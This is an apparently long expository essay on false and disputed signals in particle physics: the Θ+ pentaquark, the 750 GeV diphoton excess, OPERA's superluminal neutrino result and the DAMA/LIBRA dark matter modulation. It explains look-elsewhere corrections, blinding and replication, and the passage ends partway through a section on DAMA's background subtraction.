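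Another experiment repeated CLAS's deuterium measurement with the same detector. It had more than 30 times the beam exposure, but only about six times as many events after the analysts matched the original photon energies and magnet setting. In *Search for the Θ+ pentaquark in the reaction γd → pK−K+n*, McKinnon, Hicks and colleagues found no peak. They then used the new data to work out the shape of the background in the old data. This reduced the original excess from 43 events to 25 ± 9 and its significance from 5.2σ to 3.1σ.

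Hicks, in *Search for the Θ+ in Photoproduction on the Deuteron*, attributes the original peak to an underestimated background combined with a statistical fluctuation. He calls the repeat "blind" because it used the cuts from the earlier paper. This fixed the method rather than hiding the result, but it still removed much of the first analysis's freedom to tune cuts.

Internal checks had not prevented the mistake. *A Bayesian analysis of pentaquark signals from CLAS data* (Ireland, McKinnon and colleagues, 2007) reports that both CLAS measurements had gone through parallel analyses and internal review. The team divided the new data into five samples, each as large as the old one, and several showed peak-like features that varied in position and shape. Chance should not so easily produce something that resembles a real 5σ excess. The team also calculated odds of about 17 to 1 against a peak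 in the full new data set. *Comment on "Bayesian Analysis of Pentaquark Signals from CLAS Data"* (2008) disputes their statistical method, but the false peaks in the smaller samples are visible without it.

The COSY-TOF team also failed to reproduce its own signal when it collected more data, according to *Present status on experimental search for pentaquarks* (2014). By 2006 the Particle Data Group had cut the Θ⁺'s rating to one star, and Trilling called the conclusion that it did not exist "compelling". Wohl gave the group's final verdict in *Pentaquarks* (2008), describing the episode as a discovery followed by an "undiscovery".

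### The claims that remain

A few physicists still defend the Θ⁺. Their best argument is that DIANA found its peak with a beam of positive kaons, which can combine directly with neutrons to form a Θ⁺. No other experiment with a positive result used such a beam, according to *Pentaquarks and Maxim V. Polyakov* (2024). The Belle experiment in Japan looked for the same reaction using kaons that struck its detector material, and found nothing. Belle's upper limit on the width of the Θ⁺ was 0.64 MeV at DIANA's mass, while DIANA's data imply 0.9 ± 0.3 MeV, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other.

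LEPS also saw a peak in later data from deuterium. *Twenty years of Θ+* (2024) reports that LEPS2, the successor to LEPS, began collecting new data for the search at the end of 2022. Some CLAS physicists published a positive result in 2012 from a different kind of analysis, but the CLAS collaboration did not approve it. SVD-2 claimed to confirm its signal at 8σ, but another experiment with the same 70 GeV proton beam and a similar amount of data found no signal.

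The pentaquarks that LHCb has observed since 2015 are different particles from the Θ⁺. They contain a charm quark and a charm antiquark, have nearly three times the mass claimed for the Θ⁺, and are not evidence that it exists.

### How ten groups could agree on a false particle

Most of the claimed signals contained fewer than 100 events, and such small samples made false peaks more likely. Dzierba and colleagues modelled CLAS's deuterium data without any pentaquark, allowing for ordinary particles that decay into two kaons and leave a broad bump at low mass. Three of their 20 simulated samples had a sharp peak near 1540 MeV, and they estimated the chance of such a peak at about 20%.

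If that chance applied to every experiment, ten experiments would produce about two false peaks. Chance could still explain ten claims if many more groups had looked and found nothing. Otherwise, something else must have made false peaks more common, and the analysts' choices are the most likely explanation.

CLAS's proton measurement is the clearest example. It had the highest significance of all, at 7.8σ, but its mass plot showed no peak until the analysts restricted the angles of the outgoing particles to remove background. Dzierba and colleagues simulated an ordinary reaction and found that the same restrictions, or cuts, could produce similar peaks, depending on details of the simulation. Trilling writes that across the field, cuts "seemed specifically designed" to make signals look convincing. Analysts could do this unintentionally, because they know from the claimed mass where a successful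 cut should leave a peak.

Some experiments may also have shared a fault that creates a peak near this mass. Most of the later claims relied on decays to a proton and a neutral kaon, with the kaon identified from a pair of pions. Reconstruction software sometimes records one particle's track twice. When a Λ particle decays into a proton and a pion, the software can label the copy of the proton's track as a second pion. If the Λ is moving fast, the proton and the two apparent pions have a combined mass near 1540 MeV. Dzierba and colleagues demonstrated this effect in a simulation, but the simulation does not prove that duplicate tracks caused any particular claim.

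Null results came too late to slow the early claims. Schumacher's *The Rise and Fall of Pentaquarks in Experiments* describes a "bandwagon" of positive reports that lasted until about the middle of 2004, after which most reports were negative. Part of the delay was unavoidable because CLAS needed new data to repeat its experiments. But groups could search old data quickly, and those that found nothing had less reason to publish than those that found a peak. By the end of 2005, theorists had also written more than 550 papers on pentaquarks, which must have made a positive result more attractive.

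Trilling doubts that some of the supporting results would have been published without the first claim. He argues that a confirmation should meet about the same standard of proof as a discovery, because physicists cannot otherwise hope to separate the new evidence from the first claim's influence.

### Two photons at 750 GeV

In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS presented their first searches for heavy particles decaying into two photons at a new collision energy of 13 TeV. *Phenomenology of a 750 GeV Singlet* (2015) reports that both found an excess near 750 GeV, with a local significance of 3.6σ at ATLAS and 2.6σ at CMS. Assuming that the supposed particle had a width of about 45 GeV gave a better fit to the ATLAS excess and raised the local significance there to 3.9σ.

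Both collaborations also reported global significances, which were much lower. ATLAS's paper, *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016), gives a global significance of 2.1σ. After CMS added more data, its local significance was 2.8 to 2.9σ and its global significance was below 1σ, according to *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015). Including CMS's earlier 8 TeV data raised these to 3.4σ and 1.6σ.

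Many theorists were less cautious and proposed explanations of the excess within days. Hundreds of papers followed. One of the earliest, *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015), combined the experiments' results and called the excess "strong evidence for new physics".

The two-photon excess at 750 GeV then disappeared. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) shows the data that ATLAS and CMS collected by the summer of 2016, with nothing noticeable at that mass in either experiment.

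In 2015 the ATLAS and CMS analysts had no particular region to hide, because no theory had predicted a signal at 750 GeV in particular. By 2016 they knew where to look, and hiding the new data near 750 GeV would have protected against tuning. But the teams had already published their analyses, which limited what they could change without explanation. Unlike the groups that searched old data for the Θ⁺, they also had data from new collisions, which could not contain the original fluctuation.

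### Correcting for all the places searched

A short calculation connects the local and global p-values. Suppose that analysts search N independent places and find an excess with a local p-value of p_local. The chance that background alone produces no excess that large at one place is 1 − p_local, and the chance of none at all N places is (1 − p_local)^N. The chance of at least one is therefore

$$p_{\text{global}} \approx 1-(1-p_{\text{local}})^N$$

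When N × p_local is small, this is close to N × p_local. For ATLAS:

- A local significance of 3.9σ corresponds to a p-value of 0.000048.
- A global significance of 2.1σ corresponds to a p-value of 0.018.
- Dividing the second by the first gives N of roughly 370.

ATLAS's search was therefore equivalent to looking in about 370 separate places, though the published significances are rounded, so the number could be from about 270 to 520. This number, the ratio of the two p-values, is called the trial factor. *Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives a typical range of about 10 to 100, and about 300 for a search for gamma rays from clusters of galaxies, so ATLAS's trial factor was large but not unique.

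ATLAS used simulations instead of this formula to calculate its global significance, because neighbouring masses are not independent and the search also varied the particle's width. Its analysts simulated data sets containing only background and found the largest excess in each, across all the masses and widths searched. The global p-value is the share of these excesses that are at least as large as the one in the real data.

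The figure of 370 places also depends on the local significance of the excess. *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (2010) shows that, in a scan over one quantity such as mass, the trial factor grows roughly in proportion to that significance. Analysts who applied ATLAS's factor to a 5σ excess in the same data would therefore correct too little.

It is harder to decide which searches a correction should cover. ATLAS corrected for one kind of search, but the collaboration ran many others, and an excess in any of them would have attracted attention. In earlier data, ATLAS had already seen an excess near 2 TeV in pairs of W and Z bosons, with a global significance of 2.5σ. A particle that caused it should also have appeared in other decays, but did not. Grosso and colleagues add that analysts who check their data repeatedly as it accumulates get extra chances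 to see a fluctuation, and that a correction for the final data set does not account for those chances.

### Was chance enough?

ATLAS's global significance of 2.1σ was weak evidence, but CMS saw an excess at nearly the same mass. If the mass to test were taken from ATLAS's data, CMS's local significance of 2.6σ would be the fair measure of CMS's evidence. Combining the two as equally sensitive experiments then gives (2.1 + 2.6)/√2, or 3.3σ. Background alone would produce a result at least that strong about once in 2,000 tries, so the theorists who claimed more than 3σ had some basis for doing so.

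However, the LHC collaborations had many opportunities for such a coincidence. The chance of at least one coincidence this strong in 100 comparable pairs of searches is about 4 or 5%, which is low, but an unknown particle was also unlikely.

The evidence also depended on how ATLAS modelled its background. In January 2016, Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues pointed out in *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation* that ATLAS had fitted a smooth curve almost entirely to the plentiful data at low masses. When they used a more flexible curve, the local significance fell from 3.9σ to 2σ. In a search equivalent to checking hundreds of separate places, an excess of 2σ somewhere is almost certain. Their curve was not necessarily the right one, but the result was less secure than 3.9σ suggests because it depended so much on which reasonable curve was chosen.

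A similar correction is not enough to repair the Θ⁺ claims. Groups that accepted a peak anywhere between about 1520 and 1555 MeV had only a few independent places to find one, which might have tripled the chance of a false peak. The freedom to try different cuts and background curves increased that chance further, by an amount that nobody can reconstruct without a record of every attempt. Analysis choices therefore probably created much of the agreement on the Θ⁺, while an ordinary fluctuation, perhaps helped by the background curve, is enough to explain the photon excess.

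### Warning signs at the time

Physicists could see most of the problems with the Θ⁺ by 2004. Trilling notes that the Particle Data Group's review that year mentioned underestimated backgrounds, suspicious cuts and inconsistent masses, even though it gave the particle three stars. Older experiments with kaons had found no sign of the particle, so if it existed, its width could be no more than 1 or 2 MeV.

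Comparison with the Λ(1520) also cast doubt on the Θ⁺. LEPS claimed 19 Θ⁺ events in a sample with only 25 Λ(1520) particles, whereas BABAR found about 100,000 Λ(1520) particles and no Θ⁺. Defenders could argue that BABAR's collisions rarely produce pentaquarks, but they then had to explain why so many other kinds of collision would produce them more often.

ATLAS and CMS both saw an excess near 750 GeV, but ATLAS's data favoured a wide particle, while CMS's largest excess was for a narrow one. The earlier data at 8 TeV showed only a mild excess. ATLAS's results at 8 and 13 TeV differed by 1.2σ or 2.1σ, depending on how the particle was assumed to form. None of this ruled out a new particle, and both experiments had good reason to keep looking. Neither had claimed a discovery when the new data arrived.

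## The OPERA neutrino result and the fault that blinding could not catch

The photon excess disappeared with more data because it was a fluctuation. In 2011 the OPERA collaboration measured neutrinos that seemed to travel slightly faster than light, which special relativity forbids, and this anomaly became more significant with new data. The analysis was blind, but blinding could not catch the main cause, which was a loose cable.

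OPERA was a detector in the underground Gran Sasso Laboratory in Italy. Physicists built it to observe neutrinos changing from one type to another on their way from CERN, but they could also use it to time the journey. According to *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* (Adam, Agafonova et al., 2011), a neutrino's mass should slow it below the speed of light by less than one part in 10¹⁹, which is too little to measure. Any measurable difference would therefore point to either new physics or a mistake.

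### Timing neutrinos over 730 km

Light takes about 2.44 milliseconds to travel the 730 km from CERN to Gran Sasso. Surveyors measured the distance to within 20 cm, which adds an uncertainty of only 0.67 nanoseconds (ns, billionths of a second). The harder task was to compare clocks at the two laboratories to within a few nanoseconds. The measurement went as follows:

1. A CERN accelerator fired protons at a graphite target in bursts lasting 10,500 ns. The collisions produced short-lived particles, which decayed into neutrinos in a tunnel a kilometre long.
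2. A sensor upstream of the target recorded how the proton current rose and fell during each burst. Its signal took 580 ns to reach the recorder, and the laboratory's time signal took 10,085 ns to reach the same equipment.
3. Identical GPS receivers and atomic clocks at CERN and Gran Sasso linked the two time scales to about 2 ns.
4. At Gran Sasso, an 8.3 km optical fibre carried time pulses from a GPS system on the surface to OPERA's master clock underground. The team put this delay at 40,996 ns. The master clock then passed the time to the detector's electronics, which took another 4,263 ns.
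5. When a neutrino interacted, the particles it produced made plastic strips in the detector flash, and the electronics recorded the time of the earliest flash.

Nobody could tell which proton in a burst had led to a given neutrino, so the departure time of any one neutrino was uncertain by up to 10,500 ns. The team solved this statistically. It added together the proton recordings for every burst that had produced a detected neutrino, which gave a curve w(t) for the probability that a neutrino had left at each moment. It then shifted the pattern of arrival times along this curve to find the best fit, by maximising

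$$L(\delta t) = \prod_j w(t_j + \delta t)$$

Here t_j is the arrival time of neutrino j minus the time light would have needed, and δt is how much earlier the neutrinos arrived than light would have. With about 16,000 neutrinos, the statistical uncertainty on δt was only 6.9 ns.

### Blinding with old calibrations

To hide the answer, the analysts used calibration values from 2006, before the team upgraded the timing systems. Some delays were missing, and the light travel time was calculated from a different starting point. The analysts therefore saw neutrinos arriving 1,048.5 ns early, a difference far too large to be meaningful. They kept the old values until they had surveyed the distance and calibrated every element of the timing chains, and then made all the corrections together.

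| What the team updated | Change in δt (ns) |
|---|---|
| Distance and starting point | −798.7 |
| Proton sensor at CERN | −580.0 |
| GPS synchronisation | +350.7 |
| Start signal for the proton recorder | +30.0 |
| OPERA detector and electronics | +17.4 |
| Time signal at CERN | −7.2 |
| Total | −987.8 |

Subtracting 987.8 ns from 1,048.5 ns gives the early arrival that Adam and colleagues reported in September 2011, 60.7 ± 6.9 (statistical) ± 7.4 (systematic) ns. This would have put the neutrinos about 18 metres ahead of light. The two uncertainties combine to 10.1 ns, so the result was 6.0σ from zero.

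This blinding was weaker than a secret clock setting held by outsiders, because a member with the new calibrations could have done the subtraction early. But there is no sign that anyone biased the result, and since the expected answer was zero, bias toward it would more likely have hidden the anomaly than created it.

The table of corrections has no entry for the 8.3 km fibre. The team used the same delay of 40,996 ns before and after unblinding and gave it an uncertainty of 1 ns. If that delay was wrong, the hidden value and the final value were wrong by the same amount.

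### What the checks could test

The collaboration tested the result in many ways, some before the September announcement and others in the following two months.

| Check | Result | Possible fault it tested |
|---|---|---|
| German metrology institute compares the GPS systems with a portable device | 2.3 ± 0.9 ns difference, which the team corrected | The time link between laboratories |
| Analysis of 100 simulated data sets with a known shift | Shift recovered to 0.3 ns | The fitting method |
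| Day against night | 17.1 ± 15.5 ns difference | Effects that vary daily |
| Low-energy against high-energy neutrinos | 14.0 ± 26.2 ns difference | Effects that depend on energy |
| Matching each neutrino to its own burst | 54.5 ns early, against 57.8 in the updated main analysis | The use of one combined proton curve |
| Very short proton pulses | 62.1 ± 3.7 ns early | The statistical matching as a whole |

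The most impressive of these checks used short pulses. Physicists outside the collaboration had questioned the statistical matching, for example in *A conceptual issue on the statistical determination of the neutrino velocity* (2011). From 22 October to 6 November 2011, CERN therefore sent pulses about 3 ns long, spaced 524 ns apart, so the team could match each neutrino to one pulse and time it individually. The beam had about one-sixtieth of its usual intensity, and only 20 neutrinos passed the selection. Their times had a spread of 16.4 ns, so the average was uncertain by 16.4/√20, or 3.7 ns. The updated main analysis used 15,223 neutrinos and had a larger statistical uncertainty of 7.8 ns.

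This test removed most of the doubt about the matching, and a post on the blog Science 2.0 describes the claim as "fortified" by it. But the neutrinos' arrival times still came from the same detector, through the same fibre and master clock. None of the checks in the table could have exposed a constant delay in that fibre. The team had also found that its data from 2009, 2010 and 2011 agreed, but this comparison could only have revealed a fault that began or ended during those years.

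### A loose fibre and a fast clock

On 22 February 2012, the OPERA collaboration acknowledged two possible sources of error. Scientific American's *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* reports that the collaboration had not yet measured their effect and did not know whether they explained the result.

The larger fault was in the connection between the 8.3 km fibre and the master clock. The connector was not fully screwed in, so the time pulses reached the clock about 73 ns later than the team assumed. The underground clock therefore ran behind, and the electronics time-stamped each neutrino about 73 ns too early.

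The other fault made neutrinos seem late. The master clock's oscillator ran fast, gaining about 124 ns every second. The electronics restarted their count every 0.6 seconds, so the error grew from zero to about 74 ns in each cycle. The error in a neutrino's measured arrival time therefore depended on when in the cycle it arrived.

In a revised version of their paper in July 2012, Adam and colleagues corrected both faults and obtained

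$$\delta t = 6.5 \pm 7.4\ \text{(statistical)}\ ^{+8.3}_{-8.0}\ \text{(systematic)}\ \text{ns}$$

which is consistent with the speed of light. The short-pulse result fell from 62.1 to −1.9 ± 3.7 ns. The main result had dropped by about 51 ns, so if the fibre had made the neutrinos seem 73 ns early, the clock had hidden roughly 20 ns of that.

A larger clock error could have cancelled the fibre error. OPERA would then have found that neutrinos travel at the speed of light, and probably nobody would have looked for either fault. The collaboration kept searching because the result was implausible, but this habit can leave mistakes undetected when a result looks right.

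### Dating the shift with muons

Physicists found the loose connector in the winter of 2011–12, but the evidence that it had been loose for three years came from LVD, a neighbouring detector built to detect neutrinos from collapsing stars. The mountain above the laboratory is unusually thin in the direction of Teramo, so some cosmic-ray muons get through it almost horizontally. About once every four days, one crossed OPERA and then LVD, roughly 160 metres away.

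In *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012) compared the times at which the two detectors recorded 306 of these muons. The muons always covered the same distance at nearly the speed of light, so the average time difference should have stayed constant. The comparison did not depend on CERN's clocks or on the distance to CERN.

| Period | Muons | Average time difference (ns) |
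|---|---|---|
| August–December 2007 | 18 | 577 ± 10 |
| January–April 2008 | 14 | 584 ± 20 |
| May–August 2008 | 23 | 628 ± 11 |
| September–December 2008 | 25 | 669 ± 11 |
| 2009 | 47 | 669 ± 9 |
| 2010 | 63 | 670 ± 8 |
| 2011 | 107 | 667 ± 5 |
| January–March 2012 | 9 | 567 ± 16 |

The difference rose in 2008, stayed level for more than three years, and returned to its old value in 2012. OPERA collected all its data on neutrino speed while the difference was high. The team had measured the fibre's delay in 2006 and 2007, so its calibration could have been correct at the time but wrong for every neutrino in the analysis.

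Agafonova and colleagues put the shift at 73 ± 9 ns, about 8σ from zero. They attributed it to OPERA because the clocks in LVD's three sections had stayed in step with one another. That agreement alone would not rule out a fault in the master clock the sections shared, but OPERA's inspection had already found the bad connection. The muon data also showed the clock error, as the muons' apparent travel time changed by 114 ± 14 ns per second of the counting cycle, consistent with the direct measurement of 124 ns per second.

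The shift appears under any reasonable grouping of the data, but its size depends on the grouping. The muons from May to August 2008 fall between the two levels, and Agafonova and colleagues grouped them with the earlier data. Without those muons, the shift would be about 90 ns. The physicists already knew they were trying to explain an early arrival of about 60 ns, and they don't describe fixing the groups in advance.

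### Neighbouring detectors time the neutrinos

ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, had also recorded neutrinos from the short pulses of autumn 2011. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS beam* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, March 2012) reported that seven of these neutrinos had arrived, on average, when light would have. This was strong evidence against OPERA's result because both detectors had timed neutrinos from the same beam. An unusual property of the neutrinos, or an error in CERN's record of their departure times, should have affected both results.

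CERN sent a new series of short pulses in May 2012, and Borexino, ICARUS, LVD and OPERA measured the neutrinos' speed. In June, CERN announced that all four results were consistent with the speed of light. OPERA published its full analysis of this run separately, in Adam, Agafonova and colleagues' *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* (2012).

These four detectors used the same beam and laboratory, so their agreement could not rule out every shared timing error. That June, MINOS, which used a beam from Fermilab instead, also announced a preliminary neutrino speed consistent with the speed of light.

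### Should OPERA have announced the result?

Antonio Ereditato, OPERA's spokesperson, announced the anomaly on 22 September 2011. Dario Autiero, who coordinated its physics work, presented it in a worldwide broadcast the next day. The collaboration had spent about six months looking for an error without finding one, and CERN invited other physicists to scrutinise the result and, ideally, repeat the measurement. VOA notes that critics attacked Ereditato even though he had asked others to challenge the finding. There was also a good reason in principle to announce the result, since a collaboration that publishes expected results but withholds surprising ones creates the kind of bias that blinding is supposed to prevent.

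Luca Stanco, who led the collaboration's group in Padua, thought the result was too preliminary and did not sign the first draft of the paper. His name is on the November version, which followed the short-pulse run. The case for waiting was that the 6σ significance included only the errors the team had thought of, and did not account for a delay that was wrong by 73 times its stated uncertainty. Evidence from a 1987 supernova also counted against the claim. Its neutrinos had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, while OPERA's result implied a difference of 25 parts in a million. The supernova neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, so both results could be true only if the effect depended strongly on energy, and OPERA saw no sign of that in its data.

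The dispute continued after the faults became public. In late March 2012, representatives of OPERA's member institutions voted on motions of no confidence in Ereditato and Autiero. Stanco told Physics World that 55% had voted against Ereditato, short of the 67% needed. Gizmodo, citing the journal Science, gives the count as 16 of 29 group leaders, also 55%. Both men resigned anyway, Ereditato on 29 March and Autiero a day later. Commissariat's *Have superluminal claims been put to rest?* (2012) reports that Autiero felt long-standing tensions in the collaboration had become impossible to resolve, and that media attention had made them worse.

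OPERA was right to report the result, but it could have done one more test first. The announcement probably helped bring about the short-pulse run and the measurements by other detectors. But checks of OPERA's own equipment revealed the faults, and the muon comparison used data from two detectors in the same laboratory. By the end of 2010, those detectors had already recorded 190 of the 306 muons, including the jump in 2008. LHCb requires its analysts to reproduce a known ratio before they evaluate an unknown one. Under a similar rule, OPERA would have timed muons of known speed with the same fibre and clock before unblinding the speed of the neutrinos.

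## Repeating DAMA/LIBRA with the same detector material

Physicists explained OPERA's anomaly within a year, but another anomaly from the Gran Sasso laboratory has persisted since 1997. The DAMA collaboration reports that its sodium iodide crystals register slightly more low-energy events in early summer than in early winter. It attributes the difference to dark matter, unseen matter that makes up about 27% of the universe. The result has become more significant with more data, so it is not a fluctuation, but no other experiment has seen it.

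### Why the signal should peak in June

The Sun moves through a halo of dark matter that surrounds our galaxy, so dark matter should stream through the Earth like a wind. The Earth also circles the Sun at 30 km per second. In early June it is moving in the same direction as the Sun, which makes the wind fastest, and in early December it is moving the opposite way. If dark matter particles sometimes strike atomic nuclei in a detector, the event rate should therefore follow

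$$R(t) = R_0 + S_m\cos\left(2\pi\,\frac{t-t_0}{1\ \text{year}}\right)$$

where R₀ is the average rate, S_m is the size of the yearly variation (the modulation) and t₀ is about 2 June. Physicists can look for this pattern without knowing exactly how much of R₀ is background.

Sodium iodide with a little thallium added gives off a flash of light when a particle deposits energy in it. DAMA watched for these flashes with about 100 kg of crystals from 1995 to 2002. Its successor, DAMA/LIBRA, used 25 crystals totaling about 250 kg from 2003 to 2024. *The SABRE South Technical Design Report Executive Summary* (2024) gives the combined exposure as 2.86 tonne-years and the modulation as 10.1 ± 0.7 events per day per tonne per keV (thousand electronvolts), for energies from 2 to 6 keV. The background is about 800 in the same units. Over the whole detector and energy range, DAMA/LIBRA therefore counted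 roughly 800 events a day, and the count rose and fell by about 10 over the year.

The modulation has a significance of 13.7σ and a period within 0.2% of a year. It peaks on day 142.4 ± 4.2, about ten days (2.4 standard deviations) before 2 June. DAMA's *First model independent results from DAMA/LIBRA-phase2* (2018) reported a peak at day 145 ± 5 and described it as agreeing well with dark matter. The modulation appears only below 6 keV and only in events that involve a single crystal. Dark matter should behave this way, because a particle that interacts so rarely would almost never strike two crystals.

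### Why xenon and germanium did not settle it

Detectors made of other materials have found no dark matter. Martinez, Maruyama and Sarsa (2026), who belong to the two collaborations that have repeated DAMA's search, review the evidence in *Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors*. They estimate that the xenon experiments are more than ten million times as sensitive as DAMA to the standard kind of dark matter particle.

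That comparison depends on how dark matter interacts with each nucleus. A particle transfers energy most efficiently to a nucleus of similar mass, and sodium is much lighter than germanium or xenon. The interaction might also depend on the nucleus's spin, or on whether the particle couples to protons or neutrons. Theorists have listed up to 15 possible forms of interaction, some of which depend on the particle's speed. With so many options, a theorist can look for a particle that would produce a signal in sodium iodide but almost none in xenon.

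Experiments have removed much of this freedom. Detectors containing fluorine exclude an interaction with the spin of protons, xenon detectors exclude one with the spin of neutrons, and a Korean experiment with caesium iodide tested collisions with iodine. DAMA's own later data also fit the simplest model poorly. The early data, above 2 keV, fitted either a light particle that mostly struck sodium or a heavy one that mostly struck iodine. Below 2 keV, the modulation should have risen sharply for the light particle and fallen for the heavy one. When DAMA/LIBRA lowered its threshold to 1 keV, the modulation rose smoothly instead.

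DAMA replies that a dark matter explanation still works given the uncertainties in the dark matter halo, nuclear structure and the detector's response. Martinez and colleagues answer that fitting all the experiments would require fine-tuning. This argument could continue as long as someone can propose another model. Repeating the experiment with the same material avoids most of the argument, because any dark matter that interacts with sodium iodide in Italy should interact with it in the same way in Spain or South Korea.

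### ANAIS-112 and COSINE-100

ANAIS-112 ran from August 2017 to January 2026 in the Canfranc Underground Laboratory in Spain, with nine 12.5 kg crystals. COSINE-100 ran in South Korea from October 2016 to March 2023. It had eight crystals, but its analysts excluded three that collected too little light or were too noisy, leaving 61.3 kg. The crystals were surrounded by 2,200 litres of liquid scintillator, which also flashes when radiation strikes it, so the team could reject events in which radiation struck both the liquid and a crystal.

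To guard against bias, COSINE-100's analysts hid the times of events in the energy range of interest, which concealed any yearly pattern but left the energies visible. *COSINE-100 Full Dataset Challenges the Annual Modulation Signal of DAMA/LIBRA* (Carlin, Cho and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team developed its methods on at most three years of data with these times hidden, then tested its fit on simulated data with modulations from −2 to +2 times DAMA's before unblinding the full data set.

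ANAIS also developed a blind protocol, for energies from 1 to 6 keV, according to the *Snowmass2021 Cosmic Frontier White Paper* (2022). But the team had already opened half of its six-year data set for *Annual modulation results from three-year exposure of ANAIS-112* (2021), and later changed the software that separates real flashes from noise. The change probably did little harm, because the team trained the new software on flashes from a neutron source and noise from a dummy module with no crystal, so it did not need to look at the dark matter data.

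*Towards a robust model-independent test of the DAMA/LIBRA dark matter signal* (Amaré, Apilluelo and colleagues, 2025) reports the six-year ANAIS result. *Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112* (Carlin, Cho and colleagues, 2025) then combines that result with COSINE-100's full data. All these fits fix the period at one year and the peak at 2 June.

| Experiment | Modulation, 1–6 keV | Modulation, 2–6 keV |
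|---|---|---|
| DAMA | 10.5 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 0.8 |
| ANAIS-112 (626 kg-years) | −0.4 ± 2.5 | 1.1 ± 2.5 |
| COSINE-100 (358 kg-years) | 1.7 ± 2.9 | 5.3 ± 3.1 |
| ANAIS-112 and COSINE-100 combined | 0.5 ± 1.9 | 2.7 ± 1.9 |

The values are in events per day per tonne per keV. The abstract of the combined paper gives the last uncertainty as 2.1, but a weighted average of the two results gives 1.9.

ANAIS and DAMA differ by 10.9 in the wider energy range, with an uncertainty of √(2.5² + 1.1²), or 2.7. ANAIS therefore excludes DAMA's modulation at 4.0σ in that range, and at 3.5σ between 2 and 6 keV. The combined result excludes it at 4.7σ and 3.5σ in the same two ranges, respectively.

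The strength of COSINE-100's own evidence depends on the energy range. Its paper reports a 3.57σ exclusion between 1 and 3 keV, where DAMA's modulation is 19.1 ± 2.0 and COSINE-100 found 0.4 ± 5.0. Between 2 and 6 keV, COSINE-100's value is only about 1.5 standard deviations below DAMA's and 1.7 above zero. Martinez and colleagues attribute the high value to a small upward fluctuation early in the data. An earlier COSINE-100 paper, *Search for a Dark Matter-Induced Annual Modulation Signal in NaI(Tl)* (2019), found 8.3 ± 6.8, compatible with both DAMA's value and zero. The exclusion between 2 and 6 keV still relies mainly on ANAIS.

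### Could the crystals be too impure?

DAMA's crystals are purer than those used in either replication. They contain at most 30 millionths of a becquerel of radioactive lead-210 per kilogram, where one becquerel is one decay per second. The ANAIS and COSINE-100 crystals contain between 700 and 3,150 millionths of a becquerel per kilogram. As a result, ANAIS has about four times DAMA's background.

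A higher background makes a modulation harder to measure, but it does not remove it. For a detector of mass M that runs for a time T, with a background rate B in an energy range ΔE, the uncertainty on the modulation is roughly

$$\sigma(S_m) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2B}{M\,T\,\Delta E}}$$

The factor of 2 arises because the square of a cosine averages one half over a year. For ANAIS, B is 3.23 events per day per kg per keV, M × T is about 228,600 kg-days and ΔE is 5 keV. The formula gives an uncertainty of 0.0024 in the same units as B, or 2.4 per tonne, close to the 2.5 from the team's fit. DAMA's lower background would have roughly halved the uncertainty, but 2.5 is already small compared with a modulation of 10.5.

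The ANAIS team checked this by adding DAMA's modulation to 20,000 simulated experiments, and its fit recovered the right size on average. The team also simulated changes in the share of real flashes that the software keeps. That share would have had to fluctuate by about 5% for the team to have a realistic chance of missing the modulation, and the measured fluctuations were about 0.3%.

### Light from a recoiling nucleus

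The most serious objection concerns the energy scale. A nucleus recoiling from a collision produces much less light than an electron with the same energy. Physicists call this ratio the quenching factor. They calibrate the crystals with X-rays and gamma rays, which set electrons in motion, so an event recorded as 4 keV could be a nucleus that recoiled with far more energy.

DAMA measured quenching factors of 0.30 for sodium and 0.09 for iodine in 1996. Most later measurements are lower. ANAIS found 0.21 and 0.066 when it assumed that the factors do not change with energy, and COSINE-100's value for sodium is about 0.13 at a recoil energy of 10 keV. If these differences are real, the same collision would appear at different energies in different experiments:

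- A sodium nucleus that gives a 2 to 6 keV flash in DAMA's crystals has a recoil energy of 2/0.3 to 6/0.3, or 6.7 to 20 keV.
- With a factor of 0.2, ANAIS would register the same recoils between 1.3 and 4.0 keV.
- COSINE-100, whose factor changes with energy, would register them between 0.85 and 3.1 keV.

Both teams repeated their fits in these shifted ranges. ANAIS found a modulation of 0.0 ± 2.3 (per 3.3 keV of recoil energy), which excludes DAMA's modulation at 4.2σ. COSINE-100 excluded DAMA's at about 3.2σ, falling to 2.8σ for collisions with iodine.

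If DAMA's and ANAIS's crystals have different quenching factors, the modulation can appear at a different energy in ANAIS, but it would be hidden only if it fell below ANAIS's 1 keV threshold. For DAMA's entire 2 to 6 keV range to fall below that threshold, DAMA's crystals would have to produce six times as much light per recoil as ANAIS's. The measured quenching factors differ by a factor of about 1.5. ANAIS also found no modulation in any 1 keV step from 1 to 20 keV.

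ANAIS cannot fully test DAMA's signal between 1 and 2 keV, because those events would appear between about 0.7 and 1.3 keV in ANAIS, partly below its threshold. ANAIS also records more events at the lowest energies than its background model predicts, and the team has not yet found out why. DAMA has preliminary evidence that its modulation continues below 1 keV, where the replications are least able to test it.

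Nobody knows whether crystals differ in this way or whether the early measurement was wrong. DAMA compared the light that a neutron source produced in its detector with a simulation, while most later groups used neutron beams of a single energy, which let them work out the energy of each recoil. ANAIS has since also used DAMA's kind of source and again found lower values. The choice of neutron source is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but this result does not show what values DAMA's own crystals would give. Agreement between ANAIS and COSINE-100 cannot settle the question, because one company grew the crystals for both from similar powder.

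The uncertainty also matters only if dark matter strikes nuclei. If it strikes electrons, all three experiments can compare their energies directly.

### Can subtraction create a modulation?

Critics have also questioned how DAMA extracts its result. DAMA calculates the average event rate in each yearly cycle of data, subtracts it and fits a cosine to what remains. This is harmless if the background is constant, but a slow change in the background can create a false yearly pattern.

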